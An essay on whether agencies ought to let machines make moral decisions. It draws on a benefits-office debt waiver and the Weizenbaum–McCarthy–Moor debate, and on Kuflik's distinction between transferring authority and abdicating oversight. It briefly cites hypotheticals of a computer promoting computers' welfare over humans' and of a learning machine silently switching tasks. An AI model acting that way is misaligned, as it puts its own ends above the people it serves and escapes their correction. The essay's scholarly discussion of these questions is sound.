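# Whether machines should make moral decisions at all

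## Three questions: could machines decide, how should they, and ought they to

Scholars of moral philosophy, computer ethics and public law dispute whether people ought to let machines make moral decisions. These are decisions that weigh people's needs, claims or faults, such as who receives aid or how heavy a penalty should be. Many everyday cases come from automated administration, in which public bodies use machines to decide on benefits, debts, penalties or legal status.

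A neighbouring field, machine ethics, studies how to build computers and robots that reason about right and wrong. Mitchell Waldrop first used the name in a 1987 magazine article, according to *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018), and a 2005 symposium led to a collected volume in 2011. The field centres on the artificial moral agent, a machine that reasons morally about a situation without a person's input at the time. Much of what philosophers and engineers have written about moral machines belongs to this field, and it addresses at least three questions that are easily mistaken for one.

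An official in a benefits office might have to decide whether a family must repay 3,000 euros in housing support. The family received more than the rules allowed, partly because the form was confusing. The father has lost his job, one child is ill, and repaying at the standard rate would leave them without enough money for rent. The law lets the official waive the debt if recovering it would cause undue hardship, so she reads the file, perhaps phones the mother, and decides. Now suppose someone offers the agency a machine to make these decisions.

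The first question is whether a machine could make a moral decision. The second is how engineers should build one that makes it well. The third, which is the subject of this report, is whether an agency ought to hand the decision over even to such a machine.

People in the field distinguish these questions. Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine* lists separately whether machines can in principle make moral decisions, how to computerise such decisions, and whether humanity wants machines to make them. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, similarly distinguishes narrow machine ethics, which concerns which moral standards to build in, from wide machine ethics, which includes the question of whether there are moral decisions people should not delegate at all.

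Moral calculation is a procedure that a machine runs to weigh people's claims, harms or deserts and produce a verdict or a ranking. Delegation is giving a machine the power to settle a decision, rather than having it only supply information for one. An office can have either without the other. It might compute a hardship score for every family but leave the official free to ignore it, which is calculation without delegation. Or it might let a program write off every debt under 50 euros. The program then settles cases without weighing anything, because whoever chose the figure did the weighing beforehand.

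### What an answer to one question settles about the others

The evidence on whether machines could make moral decisions is changing quickly, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the morally relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should cover. When large language models (the programs behind chatbots) wrote free-form analyses, they met roughly 60–75% of the checklist. Zhu and Lazar instead had the models write checklists themselves, and on 100 cases three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' content.

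That is a high figure, but small models did nearly as well. LLaMA 3.1 8B captured 86.2%, more than the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet scored only 53.5% on its free-form analyses. So the new test seems mostly to measure whether a model can list considerations. A model can list hardship, honest mistake and fairness to the families who did repay without deciding anything about this family. Zhu and Lazar themselves claim only partial support for the fourth ability.

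Real files also rarely arrive as tidy dilemmas. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports an experiment in which several models did significantly worse than people at picking out relevant features buried among irrelevant details. A waiver file might similarly contain forty pages of payslips and one line about a hospital appointment. In a 2026 *Nature* paper summarised by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a team including Google DeepMind researchers argues that current tests fall short of proving moral competence, and calls for better proof before anyone relies on a model for decisions such as allocating organ transplants. For now, machines can probably list the relevant considerations, but whether they can weigh them in a messy case is unsettled.

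If machines can make moral decisions, or come close enough, engineers face the second question of how they should make them. They could write the waiver principles down as rules and have the program derive a verdict, train it on thousands of past decisions, or fix a few values and let it learn the rest from cases. Misselhorn calls these approaches top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. She is wary of purely learned systems because their behaviour is hard to predict and the reasons for their decisions are hard to reconstruct, which would matter a good deal when the family asks why it lost. Somebody also has to choose whose morality the system follows. Misselhorn thinks binding public law should govern systems that affect the vital interests of people other than the user. These answers help an agency that has already decided to buy a system, but they don't settle whether it should buy one.

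Even if machines could make moral decisions and we knew how they should make them, that wouldn't settle whether the agency should buy one. The philosopher James Moor pointed out in 1979 that computers' ability to make decisions does not mean people should give them the power to do so. The official's retired neighbour may be the best judge of hardship in town, but that gives him no say over the family's debt. Someone would have to give him that say, and would need to consider more than his good judgement, including who would answer for his mistakes and whether the family could argue with him.

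If the answer to the first question is no, and the machine cannot weigh hardship, then letting it decide the waiver is wrong for the same reason that tossing a coin would be. That doesn't end the debate, because agencies and companies use machines anyway. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit describe how Allen drove from Texas nearly to the Pacific and found that his credit card no longer worked at the petrol pump. The card company's computer had classified the purchase as suspicious and flagged the account, and he had to persuade a human agent to remove the flag. Nobody had first established that the computer was a competent judge of anything beyond spending patterns. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), argues that even if robots lack the consciousness or free will that true moral decision-making needs, builders still have to put some moral decision-making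 into them to prevent harm. The alternative he names is to stop extending such machines to ever more activities. Whether to take that alternative depends on whether machines ought to make moral decisions, so answering no to the first question leads back to the third.

Research on how machines should make moral decisions often assumes that they ought to make them. Allen, Wallach and Smit call the design of artificial moral agents "necessary and inevitable", and they postpone the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical so that they can work on machines that act as if they were. They do ask, without answering, whether the project should wait until people have settled who is responsible for the harm such agents do. They also accept that clear limits on what engineers can develop or manage would be a reason for more human intervention. But this covers only cases where the engineers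 fail, and they hardly discuss cases where the engineers succeed and the agency should still decline to use the machine.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), however, calls it a "dubious inference" to conclude that machine ethics is needed because machines act in ethically relevant ways. Some builders now state a narrower aim. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a system of several language models and frames its problem as whether such a system can support human ethical reasoning without replacing it.

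### Four degrees of delegation

"Handing over" the family's case could mean several quite different arrangements.

At the lowest degree, the machine informs. It gathers the family's income, rent, earlier debts and medical notes onto one screen for the official, who then weighs them.

At the next degree, the machine recommends a decision. The screen now also shows the word "waive" or a hardship score of 82 out of 100, and the official can follow the recommendation or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* uses the engineering term "open-loop system" for this.

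At the third degree, the machine decides subject to review, so the program grants or refuses the waiver and a person can reverse it. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik distinguished the power to override a computer case by case from the power to override it through periodic reviews, and the difference matters a great deal to the family. An official who can stop a wrong refusal this week may save their flat, while an audit that finds the same fault in the spring will improve the program for other people.

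At the highest degree, the machine's decision is final. The refusal goes out, the agency starts deducting money, and nobody has the power to reverse the result.

Misselhorn reports a parallel vocabulary among military writers. The human is "in the loop" when a person makes all the relevant decisions, "on the loop" when the machine runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when no one can intervene. In the benefits office, the official is in the loop when the machine informs or recommends, on the loop when she can review its decisions, and out of the loop when the machine makes the final decision.

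Few of the philosophers who first worked on this question supported the highest degree of delegation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares five of them, who wrote between 1979 and 1999, and finds that all agree that people cannot responsibly give computers all responsibility. Most of the current disagreement is therefore about letting machines recommend decisions and letting them decide subject to review.

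By the definition above, only the third and fourth degrees formally count as delegation, because the machine has the power to settle cases only at those degrees. But an official who handles sixty files a day and accepts every recommendation has in practice let the machine settle sixty cases, whatever her job description says. To know which degree an office is really at, we need to know how often officials depart from the machine's output and what burdens they face when they do.

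### A morally charged situation and a moral role

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between a machine being in a morally charged situation and people giving it a moral role. Their example is a therapy dog in a care home for the elderly. The dog could hurt someone, so its handlers train it to be safe and reliable, but no one demands that it reason about ethics.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's more serious example is Corti, a program that listens in on emergency calls. It correlates the caller's breathing and speech patterns with the risk of a heart attack and presents the result to the operator, who decides what to do. Although someone may be dying, they argue that Corti has no moral role, because the operator remains in charge and holds all of the responsibility. They use the case against the claim that machines in hospitals or armies will inevitably need moral reasoning, since many machines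 already do valuable work there without it.

The program that collects the family's papers is in Corti's position, but one that decides whether the family's hardship outweighs the public's claim to the money has a moral role. An agency can therefore automate much of its debt office and still leave the waiver decision to the official.

But Corti is a harder case than van Wynsberghe and Robbins allow. Any alarm of this kind needs a threshold, and a low one sends ambulances to people with panic attacks while a high one misses some heart attacks. Whoever sets the threshold trades one harm against the other, and the program applies that trade-off to every call. Misselhorn makes the same point about self-driving cars, where technical parameters can favour the passengers without anyone spelling out that this puts more risk on vulnerable people in the road. Similarly, somebody chose to show missed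 payments in red on the benefits screen and to put the child's illness under a tab marked "notes". The distinction still holds, since people made those trade-offs and the operator can still overrule the alarm. But the claim that a system only provides information needs checking, even at the lowest degree of delegation.

### Two kinds of objection

There are two kinds of objection to giving a machine the waiver decision, and people often conflate them. One is that the machine will decide badly, for example by missing the line about the hospital or reacting to the tone of the mother's letter. Zhu and Lazar cite work in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even where the right answer was fairly clear. The other objection is that there is something wrong with letting a machine decide, even when it decides well.

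To tell whether an objection is to bad decisions or to machines deciding at all, suppose that a machine waives debts in exactly the cases where the best official would, and that families get the same letter on the same day. If the objection disappears, it was about bad decisions.

Some objections clearly hold even if machines could make good moral decisions. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whom *Judging Computation* quotes, allowed in 1976 that computers might reach "correct" judicial decisions but still held that people ought not to give them the task. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins grant for argument's sake that machines might become better moral reasoners than humans, and reply that people who outsource their moral reasoning could lose the skill. That worry depends on how much they outsource. As Misselhorn notes, one can answer that people would still have many other occasions to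 practise. She then raises a deeper concern, drawn from Kant, that morality is a practice among agents who can reason with one another and make claims on one another. On this view, a machine cannot take part in that practice, so delegating even one moral decision to it might violate the practice.

Whether machines should make moral decisions is a separate question from engineering only if some objections would still apply to a machine that decided well. If the objection is that machines decide badly, engineers can try to fix the problem. When the program missed the hospital line and reacted to tone, for example, they could improve how it reads files and train it not to react to tone. Anyone who objects only on these grounds has in effect agreed to delegation once the machine does better than officials, who are tired and rushed and have favourites. Evidence that machines decide badly can also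 weaken quickly. MoReBench looked like such evidence until Zhu and Lazar gave the models a different task on the same dilemmas.

One objection is hard to classify. To show that the machine decides well, the agency needs a standard for good decisions, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that anyone has one that is free of serious philosophical objections. Two conscientious officials might well disagree about this very family. This is a doubt about the quality of the decision, though it may look like an objection that no engineering could remove. It would no longer apply if people came to agree on a standard, and until then it counts against the human official as well.

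The second kind of objection is harder to defend. A family that is behind on the rent wants the right answer soon. If a machine can provide it, anyone who still objects has to name what the family, the official or the public would lose, and show that keeping it is worth making the family wait.

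## The first debate: Wiener, Weizenbaum, McCarthy and Moor

### A machine for governing

Long before any agency could have bought a machine to make moral decisions, people tried to identify what would be lost by using one. On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* carried a review of *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in animals and machines that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had published two months earlier. The reviewer, a Dominican friar and logician named Dominique Dubarle, asked what would happen if a computer ran the state. Triclot points out in *La machine à gouverner* (2010) that there was hardly a computer in the world at the time, and none in France.

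Dubarle's article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints in full, describes in some detail how this would work. The machine would gather information on production and markets, add the average psychology of the population and the measures currently open to the government, and calculate how the situation would most probably develop. It would then pick the most favourable decision, much as a chess program picks a move. Dubarle took this picture from game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of players who each plan around the others' plans. With such a machine, the state would become the best-informed player in every game at once. Everyone else would have to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the state could bring this about without violence, just by playing well.

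Dubarle doubted that the predictions would hold, because the rules of human affairs are incomplete and change as people react to the results so far. His example was the American presidential election of the previous month, which the Gallup poll had predicted wrongly. The predictions would be stable, he thought, only if most players remained ignorant enough for the skilled ones to exploit, or willingly left their decisions to a few privileged players. A government that wants its machine to decide well therefore has a reason to keep people ignorant or docile, and Dubarle feared that a machine that worked would lead to a world state in which deliberate injustice was the condition for the masses' "statistical happiness".

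Dubarle soon stopped pressing this objection. In September 1950, Triclot reports, he wrote in the journal *Esprit* that the means for governing scientifically had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. This was true, but his objection had never depended on the machine arriving soon.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950, revised 1954) quoted the review at length and disagreed about where the danger lay. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control of anyone by itself. He worried instead that a person or group might use it to tighten their hold on everyone else, or that leaders might govern by techniques so narrow and so indifferent to human possibility that a machine might as well have devised them. He thought officials on both sides of the Cold War were already doing something like this by planning with game theory, although no single machine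 made policy. In his view, a government could therefore have the faults of a governing machine without owning one, which complicates any argument that blames computers for those faults.

Wiener also distinguished know-how, the skill of achieving purposes, from what he called "know-what", by which people decide what their purposes should be. He thought the United States had plenty of know-how and not much know-what, and he recalled a prominent American engineer who bought an expensive player-piano but was interested only in the mechanism, not particularly in the music. Wiener argued that someone with a proper sense of danger will not calmly pass to a machine the responsibility for choosing between good and evil "without continuing to accept a full responsibility for that choice". On this view, people may delegate the choice if they still answer for it.

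### Weizenbaum: the right verdict on the wrong grounds

Joseph Weizenbaum came to the question through ELIZA, a program he built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s that imitated a psychotherapist in a typed conversation. The program was simple, as Berry (2023) describes in *The Limits of Computation*. It scanned a sentence from left to right, looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords, and applied a rule attached to the keyword it found. The word "everybody" ranked above "I", so a complaint containing both could produce the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". People who typed to it nonetheless became emotionally involved very quickly, which startled Weizenbaum.

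In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that there are tasks people ought not to give to computers, and his two standard examples were the judge and the psychiatrist. He didn't set the argument out as a proof. Put in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. A computer reaches its verdicts by calculation, and calculating is a different activity from judging. Commentators often put this as the difference between deciding, which a program can do, and choosing, which it cannot.
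2. What anyone understands of human affairs depends on how they acquired their knowledge from experience, which Weizenbaum called socialisation.
3. A computer's socialisation must differ from a human being's, so its intelligence, however great, remains alien to a certain range of human concerns.
4. Sentencing a defendant and treating a psychiatric patient fall within that range.
5. A verdict in that range is acceptable only if people should be willing to accept the grounds for it.
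6. Nobody should be willing to accept the grounds of an intelligence that is alien to the matter.
7. So people ought not to give computers these tasks, even where the verdict is correct.

Critics often took Weizenbaum to be saying that computers are not clever enough. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied this and pointed to a page of his book where he had written that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He objected to where a computer's knowledge comes from. Suppose a program sentences a burglar to eighteen months, and an excellent judge would have done the same. Weizenbaum would still object, because the program has never been ashamed, locked up or burgled, and reached the number by logic alone. His argument would therefore still apply if the machine always agreed with the best official.

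The argument depends most on the fifth premise, that the grounds have to be acceptable as well as the verdict, and Weizenbaum hardly defends it. Nobody minds that a laboratory analyser identifies an infection by a route no human would take. If a criminal sentence is different, it is presumably because the court is telling the burglar that he deserves it, and he can ask why. That reply is plausible, but Weizenbaum does not make it himself.

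He also had a weaker argument, which is easy to mistake for the argument from alien grounds. In a passage that *Judging Computation* quotes, he writes that since people do not now have any ways of making computers wise, they ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This argument would no longer apply if someone found a way to make computers wise, while the argument from alien grounds is supposed to hold "always and necessarily".

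The psychiatrist is a different case from the judge, because Weizenbaum's objection here is mainly that the treatment harms the patient and everyone else, and has little to do with the machine's grounds for its decisions. When McCarthy asked what could be wrong with a therapy program that cured people, Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon. Surgeons need some psychological distance to cut into living flesh, he said, but many come to see their patients, and eventually themselves, as nothing more than objects. He argued that patients must never come to see themselves that way, and feared that therapy by computer would necessarily have this effect. He added that such therapy would change how people in general think of human beings, and that the harm to the whole culture would be too great to justify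 it.

Weizenbaum's third complaint is about answerability. Berry quotes him as saying in 1972 that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves people no basis for challenging it. Berry also traces the contrast between judging and calculating to Hannah Arendt. Weizenbaum quoted her remark that the makers of American policy "did not judge; they calculated". Those policymakers were people, like Wiener's Cold War planners, which suggests that Weizenbaum disliked a way of deciding that human officials can adopt without a computer.

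### McCarthy: test it as medicine is tested

John McCarthy, who directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford University, replied in a review called "An Unreasonable Book". In a draft dated 17 March 1976, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and then contradicted them, which made his viewpoint hard to identify. Weizenbaum answered the draft by email on 16 April, and McCarthy had a rejoinder ready two days later. Much of the exchange is about Vietnam, the Defense Department and appointments at MIT, but the rest is directly relevant to delegation.

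McCarthy had observed in the review that if nobody should do a task, computers should not do it either, and Weizenbaum agreed. They disagreed about tasks that somebody should do. Both thought psychotherapy was sometimes worth practising, and McCarthy could not see what objection remained if a program practised it successfully.

McCarthy's *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) disputes the claim that a computer's different experience makes it alien. It points out that people who are both deaf and blind can develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. An enormous difference in sensory experience therefore need not produce an alien mind. Other differences still might, because a deaf and blind child has a human body, gets hungry, and depends on the adults who raise her. Still, given McCarthy's example, Weizenbaum needs to say which differences matter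 and why. The language models that Zhu and Lazar tested had never paid rent or been ill, yet they listed most of the considerations that professional philosophers thought relevant to a dilemma. Their lists were not alien, though the models may not have understood any of what they listed.

McCarthy refused to call lobotomy a cure, because it destroys essential parts of people's personalities. This reasoning is also a reply to a large part of Weizenbaum's case, because if therapy by computer leaves patients thinking of themselves as objects, that is a grave side effect that a proper evaluation should count. McCarthy therefore proposed a public debate on whether it is immoral to attempt a psychiatric program, "assuming the precautions customary in medicine for testing efficacy and side-effects".

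Such a test could determine how the program affects its patients. It would have trouble detecting the cultural change Weizenbaum worried about, because a trial compares people who received the treatment with people who did not, and a change in how everyone thinks about human beings would affect both groups. McCarthy's answer also assumes that anything wrong with machine therapy must be one of its effects. Weizenbaum made that assumption easier to accept by describing the wrong as an effect on the patient's self-image.

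McCarthy and Weizenbaum were closer in practice than their tone suggests. McCarthy knew of no therapy program he would support, and he thought work on one was premature until people better understood mental processes. But he objected to Weizenbaum's use of the word "obscene" for even the question of what a judge or psychiatrist knows that nobody could tell a computer. He argued that if people regard a line of research as based on an obscenity, some of them will start asking how to prevent it.

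### Moor: competence is something to find out

The philosopher James Moor took up the dispute three years later and tried to separate the questions that evidence could settle from those it couldn't. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, begins with whether computers make decisions. In a narrow sense, making a decision is selecting a course of action, which a coin can do. In the broad sense, it also includes discovering and evaluating the options first. Moor's example of the broad sense is Arthur Samuel's program for playing checkers (draughts). The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a polynomial, a weighted sum of features of the board. It adjusted the weights by playing many games and eventually beat a champion. Moor calls this a paradigm of decision making. He argues that the program's lack of consciousness doesn't count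 against it, because people make complex driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

In Moor's view, how well computers can decide is an empirical question, and for most kinds of decision nobody yet knew the answer. He criticised both optimists and sceptics for pretending to know. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had announced in 1958 that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in the visible future", but Moor saw no strong evidence for this. Hubert Dreyfus had concluded that further significant progress was extremely unlikely, and Moor replied that early failures prove little about any science. The evidence he had was mixed. A program called DENDRAL matched the best human experts at working out the structure of certain families of molecules, but performed like a novice or worse in most of the rest of chemistry.

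Moor judges competence by the record of decisions and the justifications offered for them, and he gives the justifications more weight the fuzzier the standards are. When standards are clear, every decision or series of decisions is plainly right or wrong, so a bettor who keeps picking winning horses is competent even if he can't explain how he does it. When standards are fuzzy, at least some decisions can't be classified that way. For example, nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but one can read the reasons given for each of them.

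MYCIN was his example of a computer that could meet the harder test. It advised physicians on drugs for hospital patients with bacterial infections, often before anyone had identified the bacteria for certain. The physician typed in laboratory results and, later, details such as allergies and kidney function. The program then applied more than 200 rules, each giving a conclusion to draw when certain conditions held. It could display the rules behind its advice, so the physician could check its reasoning without knowing its overall record. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommended therapy acceptable in 75% of cases.

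That figure is limited evidence because it measures agreement with experts, who in some cases disagreed among themselves about the right therapy, and not how many patients recovered. MYCIN also only made recommendations, so a physician still made the decision. But the figure is enough to support Moor's modest claim that people can assess a computer under fuzzy standards at all.

Moor then applies this to Weizenbaum. Even if a computer is an outsider to human affairs, he argues, an informed outsider can be competent. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer may be very good at treating infections even though it never has one. Weizenbaum also objects that the "bases" of a computer's verdicts are unacceptable. Moor replies that "bases" could mean either the computer's internal operation or the justifications it gives, and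 that Weizenbaum has not shown that either must always be unacceptable. Moor can conceive of a machine that supports its judicial decisions with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

A program's justification is reassuring only if it reflects how the program reached its decision. MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its advice. A program that wrote its justification separately could rank a defendant by postcode and then cite the precedents skilfully. Moor says that evidence about internal operation is not essential in principle if performance is good enough. But under fuzzy standards, the justification is a large part of the performance, so someone needs to know whether it gives the program's actual reasons.

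Moor was wary of deferring to computers. In his example, a company spokesman announces that the computer has decided on a 20% layoff. The computer has only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority. Someone else decided to lay off a fifth of the staff and to choose them by seniority.

### Three maxims and a prohibition

Whether a computer should make a decision depends on more than its competence, so Moor considers some general limits on what computers should decide. He calls these limits dubious maxims and gives a counterexample to each.

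It is somewhat plausible that computers should never make decisions that people want to make for themselves, because people enjoy running their own lives. A computer that chose which shoe to put on first each morning would be a meaningless intrusion, even if it chose competently. But people might also want to make certain medical decisions, and Moor sees a powerful moral argument for letting a computer make these if it did so far better and saved many lives.

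He next considers banning machines from decisions that people make more competently. His counterexample is work, such as some factory jobs or long space voyages, that is so boring, slow or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of competence. An overloaded benefits office might be attracted to this argument for using a machine that decides worse. The argument is much easier to accept when the people spared the work also bear the mistakes, but in the benefits office the families would bear the mistakes made to spare the officials.

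Moor challenges the safest-sounding maxim, that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. He imagines that computers drive cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers, and that the accident rate soars whenever people take back control. In that case, he argues, it would be better to make overriding practically impossible. The example depends on having a clear standard, since anyone can count crashes with and without human intervention. If an official overrides a machine's refusal to waive a debt, there is no similar way to measure whether she made things better or worse, so it is much harder to argue for taking away her power to override it.

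From these cases Moor concludes that people should regard computer decision making instrumentally, and use it wherever it better promotes their values and goals. His only prohibition is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values, and the priorities among them, should be. People evaluate everything else by these norms, so they would have nothing further by which to evaluate a computer's choice of them. He mentions a computer that promoted the welfare of computers at the expense of human beings. The prohibition resembles Wiener's point about know-what, and Moor thinks people lose very little by it, because basic values stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them.

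### Can anyone keep the prohibition?

Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, revisits Moor's paper in light of current AI. Johnson objects that computers cannot be kept from choosing values, because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined with computer decision making.

The housing debt shows why this is serious. A program needs weights to turn missed rent, a sick child and an honest mistake into a hardship score of 82. If engineers fit the program to thousands of past decisions, the fitting determines those weights. The program may then treat a child's illness as equal to about two months of arrears, although no official decided that it should. That would set a priority among values, which Moor said computers should not do.

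Samuel's program also adjusted its weights, but that is no cause for worry, because its goal stayed fixed and anyone could see whether it won. Wiener had described the difference when he wrote about chess machines that learn. Their builders can make some features of the machines' behaviour preferences, which experience may alter, and others constraints, which must stay fixed. If the builders leave the rules of chess out of the constraints, the machine may switch to some other task without notice. Moor in effect wants basic values among the constraints. This is easy in chess, because people can write down the rules and what counts as winning. It is harder for a waiver, because choosing the weights is most of the decision and there is no separate result like checkmate to test them against.

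Moor could reply that people should set the weights, publish them, and bar the program from changing them. MYCIN's builders did something close to this when they wrote its rules from experts' criteria. The reply is reasonable, but it rules out programs that learn their priorities from cases, and it works only as far as an agency can state its priorities before seeing the families.

Moor's prohibition is either narrower or wider than he supposed. If it covers only the list of ultimate goods, such as life, happiness and truth, it forbids almost nothing that anyone proposes. If it covers the priorities among them, it forbids most decisions under fuzzy standards, including many by judges and psychiatrists that Moor had left open. His remark that people rarely change their basic values is true of the goods on the list, but officials, judges and doctors settle their order of importance case by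 case.

Johnson's objection undermines the idea that people can decide on values themselves and leave the remaining decisions to machines, but it does not show that machines should make none of those decisions.

### Transferring authority and abdicating it

Moor ends by discussing responsibility. The computers he has in mind are not persons and cannot be sued, so people have a continuing duty to ask what a computer is competent to do, how that competence has been demonstrated, and why, given human values, a computer is better than a person in a given situation. He fears that economic pressure will lead people to stop asking.

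Arthur Kuflik took up this duty in his 1999 paper "Computers in Control: Rational Transfer of Authority or Irresponsible Abdication of Autonomy?" He argues that an autonomous person can reasonably defer to greater expertise, human or computer, as people do when they follow a doctor's advice that they couldn't have worked out for themselves. But they cannot reasonably give up background oversight. They must be ready to check, at least from time to time, whether the expert is doing what they authorised, and to take the authority back if not.

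Kuflik's standard makes better sense of Moor's driverless cars than Moor's own discussion does. Passengers may be unable to take the wheel, but some authority still counts the accidents and can order the cars off the road, so by this standard the arrangement is a transfer. It would become an abdication if nobody counted the accidents, or if nobody could do without the cars any longer. The standard is harder to meet in the benefits office, where reviewers have to read files and judge whether the refusals were reasonable. The agency must therefore keep people who still know how to decide a waiver. Kuflik warned that people who lose touch with the experience and insight behind a program's design make their own fallibility worse.

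He also thought that people should do some tasks themselves, even where a computer would do them better. One of his examples is choosing a present for a friend. A program might pick something the friend likes more, but part of the point of the present is that the giver thought about her. The case is small, but it clearly shows that a better outcome doesn't always settle who should decide. It doesn't carry over directly to public office, because an official who waives a debt isn't expressing friendship. Anyone extending it to officials has to explain what the official owes the family besides the right answer.

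### What Moor refutes and what he leaves standing

Moor does refute Weizenbaum's claim that a computer's grounds must always be unacceptable. If a judge would be right to accept an argument from a colleague, the same argument is not made worse by coming from a machine. The origin of a machine's knowledge may be a good reason to suspect it and test it hard, but we cannot tell from the origin alone what the tests will find. Weizenbaum's inference from "alien" to "unacceptable" is therefore invalid, and McCarthy's example of deaf and blind people had already cast doubt on the premise that a computer's knowledge is alien.

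But Moor considered only two meanings of "bases", and Weizenbaum may have had a third in mind: who answers for the reasons. A judge lives under the law she applies, can be ashamed of a sentence, and must face the person she passes it on. Moor's test is whether experts find the machine's justifications as good as a human expert's. It leaves out the defendant, just as the evaluation of MYCIN left out the patients. Perhaps the defendant is entitled only to a correct and well-argued sentence, not to a judge of this sort. Moor does not address this question, but later arguments from dignity try to show that the defendant is entitled to such a judge.

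Moor also presents the instrumental view of value as a natural extension of his empiricism about competence, but the one does not follow from the other. Someone can agree that only tests will show what a machine can do and still hold that people are owed certain treatment whatever the consequences. Weizenbaum says the patient must *never* be led to regard himself as a mere object. Moor can count such treatment as a harm and ask whether the cures outweigh it. The two disagree over whether that harm should be weighed against benefits at all, and evaluating a program will not settle that.

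Weizenbaum's position has a weakness that neither critic pressed. His best example of someone who treats people as objects is a human, the surgeon. If treating people as objects is the wrong, then a hurried official who sees a family as just another file commits it too, and replacing her with a machine may not deprive the family of anything they were getting. To defend his ban on machines, Weizenbaum has to show that officials can treat people better than this and sometimes do.

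## Whether the question can be avoided

Weizenbaum, McCarthy and Moor disagreed about which decisions people should hand to computers, but all three assumed that people could still refuse. Many machine ethicists have since doubted this. Robots and programs already work in hospitals, homes and armies, where they can hurt people, so on this view it is too late to ask whether machines should make moral decisions. Matthias Scheutz, who studies robots, wrote in 2016 that the "only way to minimize human harm" is to build robots with moral competence. If he is right, it is pointless for an agency to ask whether to give a machine the waiver decision, and it should ask how to build the machine well.

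Van Wynsberghe and Robbins tested this view by collecting the reasons machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents. They say there are six reasons but discuss seven. Machine ethicists argue that such machines are inevitable, would prevent harm, would cope with situations too complex to foresee, would earn public trust, would stop people misusing them, and would reason better than people do. They also argue that building them would teach people about morality, though that is a reason to study moral machines more than to use them. The abstract leaves out complexity and the conclusion leaves out harm, so later authors respond to six or seven reasons depending on which list they follow.

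Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of machine people mean. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* uses four kinds that Moor distinguished in later work. The first kind has ethical effects, as a kettle does because it can burn someone. The second behaves acceptably because of how it was designed. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right amount but contains no principle about honesty. The third, an explicit ethical agent, contains moral principles or values and uses them to work out what to do. The fourth, a full ethical agent, would also have consciousness and free will. Nobody objects to making machines safe and reliable, and full ethical agents do not exist, so the dispute is mainly about explicit ones.

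### What is inevitable

The argument from inevitability is that robots will keep entering places where they can harm people, and that robots in such places will need to reason morally. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots are arriving, citing industry figures in which sales of professional service robots rose from 32,939 in 2014 to 41,060 in 2015, but they deny that these robots must therefore reason morally. Scheutz holds that any everyday situation can become morally charged if a machine's action or inaction could harm someone. By this reasoning, even fridges would have to be moral agents, because a networked fridge can leak its owner's data to a blackmailer. But a machine can work where lives are at stake without having a moral role, as the emergency-call program Corti does.

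*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight machine ethicists and commentators, who take up the reasons one by one and often disagree with each other. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, two of the field's founders, write that they had made a more limited prediction, that people will inevitably build autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically. They would still keep a person in the loop in some cases, such as when people disagree about the ethics. Their prediction is much easier to believe than the claim van Wynsberghe and Robbins attack, but it doesn't show that any particular decision has to go to a machine. Under the Andersons' exception, the official might even keep the decision about the waiver, since conscientious people can disagree about what the family deserves.

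Alan Winfield, a roboticist who contributed to the same reply, agrees outright that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. In 2019 he knew of only a handful, all laboratory prototypes.

Fabio Fossa, another contributor, starts from the task rather than the machine's surroundings. He argues that if a task calls for moral agency when a person does it, automating the whole task hands over its moral side too. Corti has no moral role only because it does just part of the emergency operators' job. A program that replaced the operators would have one. Fossa sees three options in such a case: forbid the automation, automate the task and ignore its moral side, or build a machine that takes the moral side into account. He prefers the last, and he thinks it naive to expect purely moral considerations to decide whether the automation goes ahead.

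This seems right about the debt office. An agency can't automate all of debt recovery, including hardship waivers, and then call the result data processing. But Fossa includes forbidding the automation among the options, and whether to forbid it is the question that was supposed to be idle. His argument shows that the agency has to ask that question early, while choosing how much of the job to automate.

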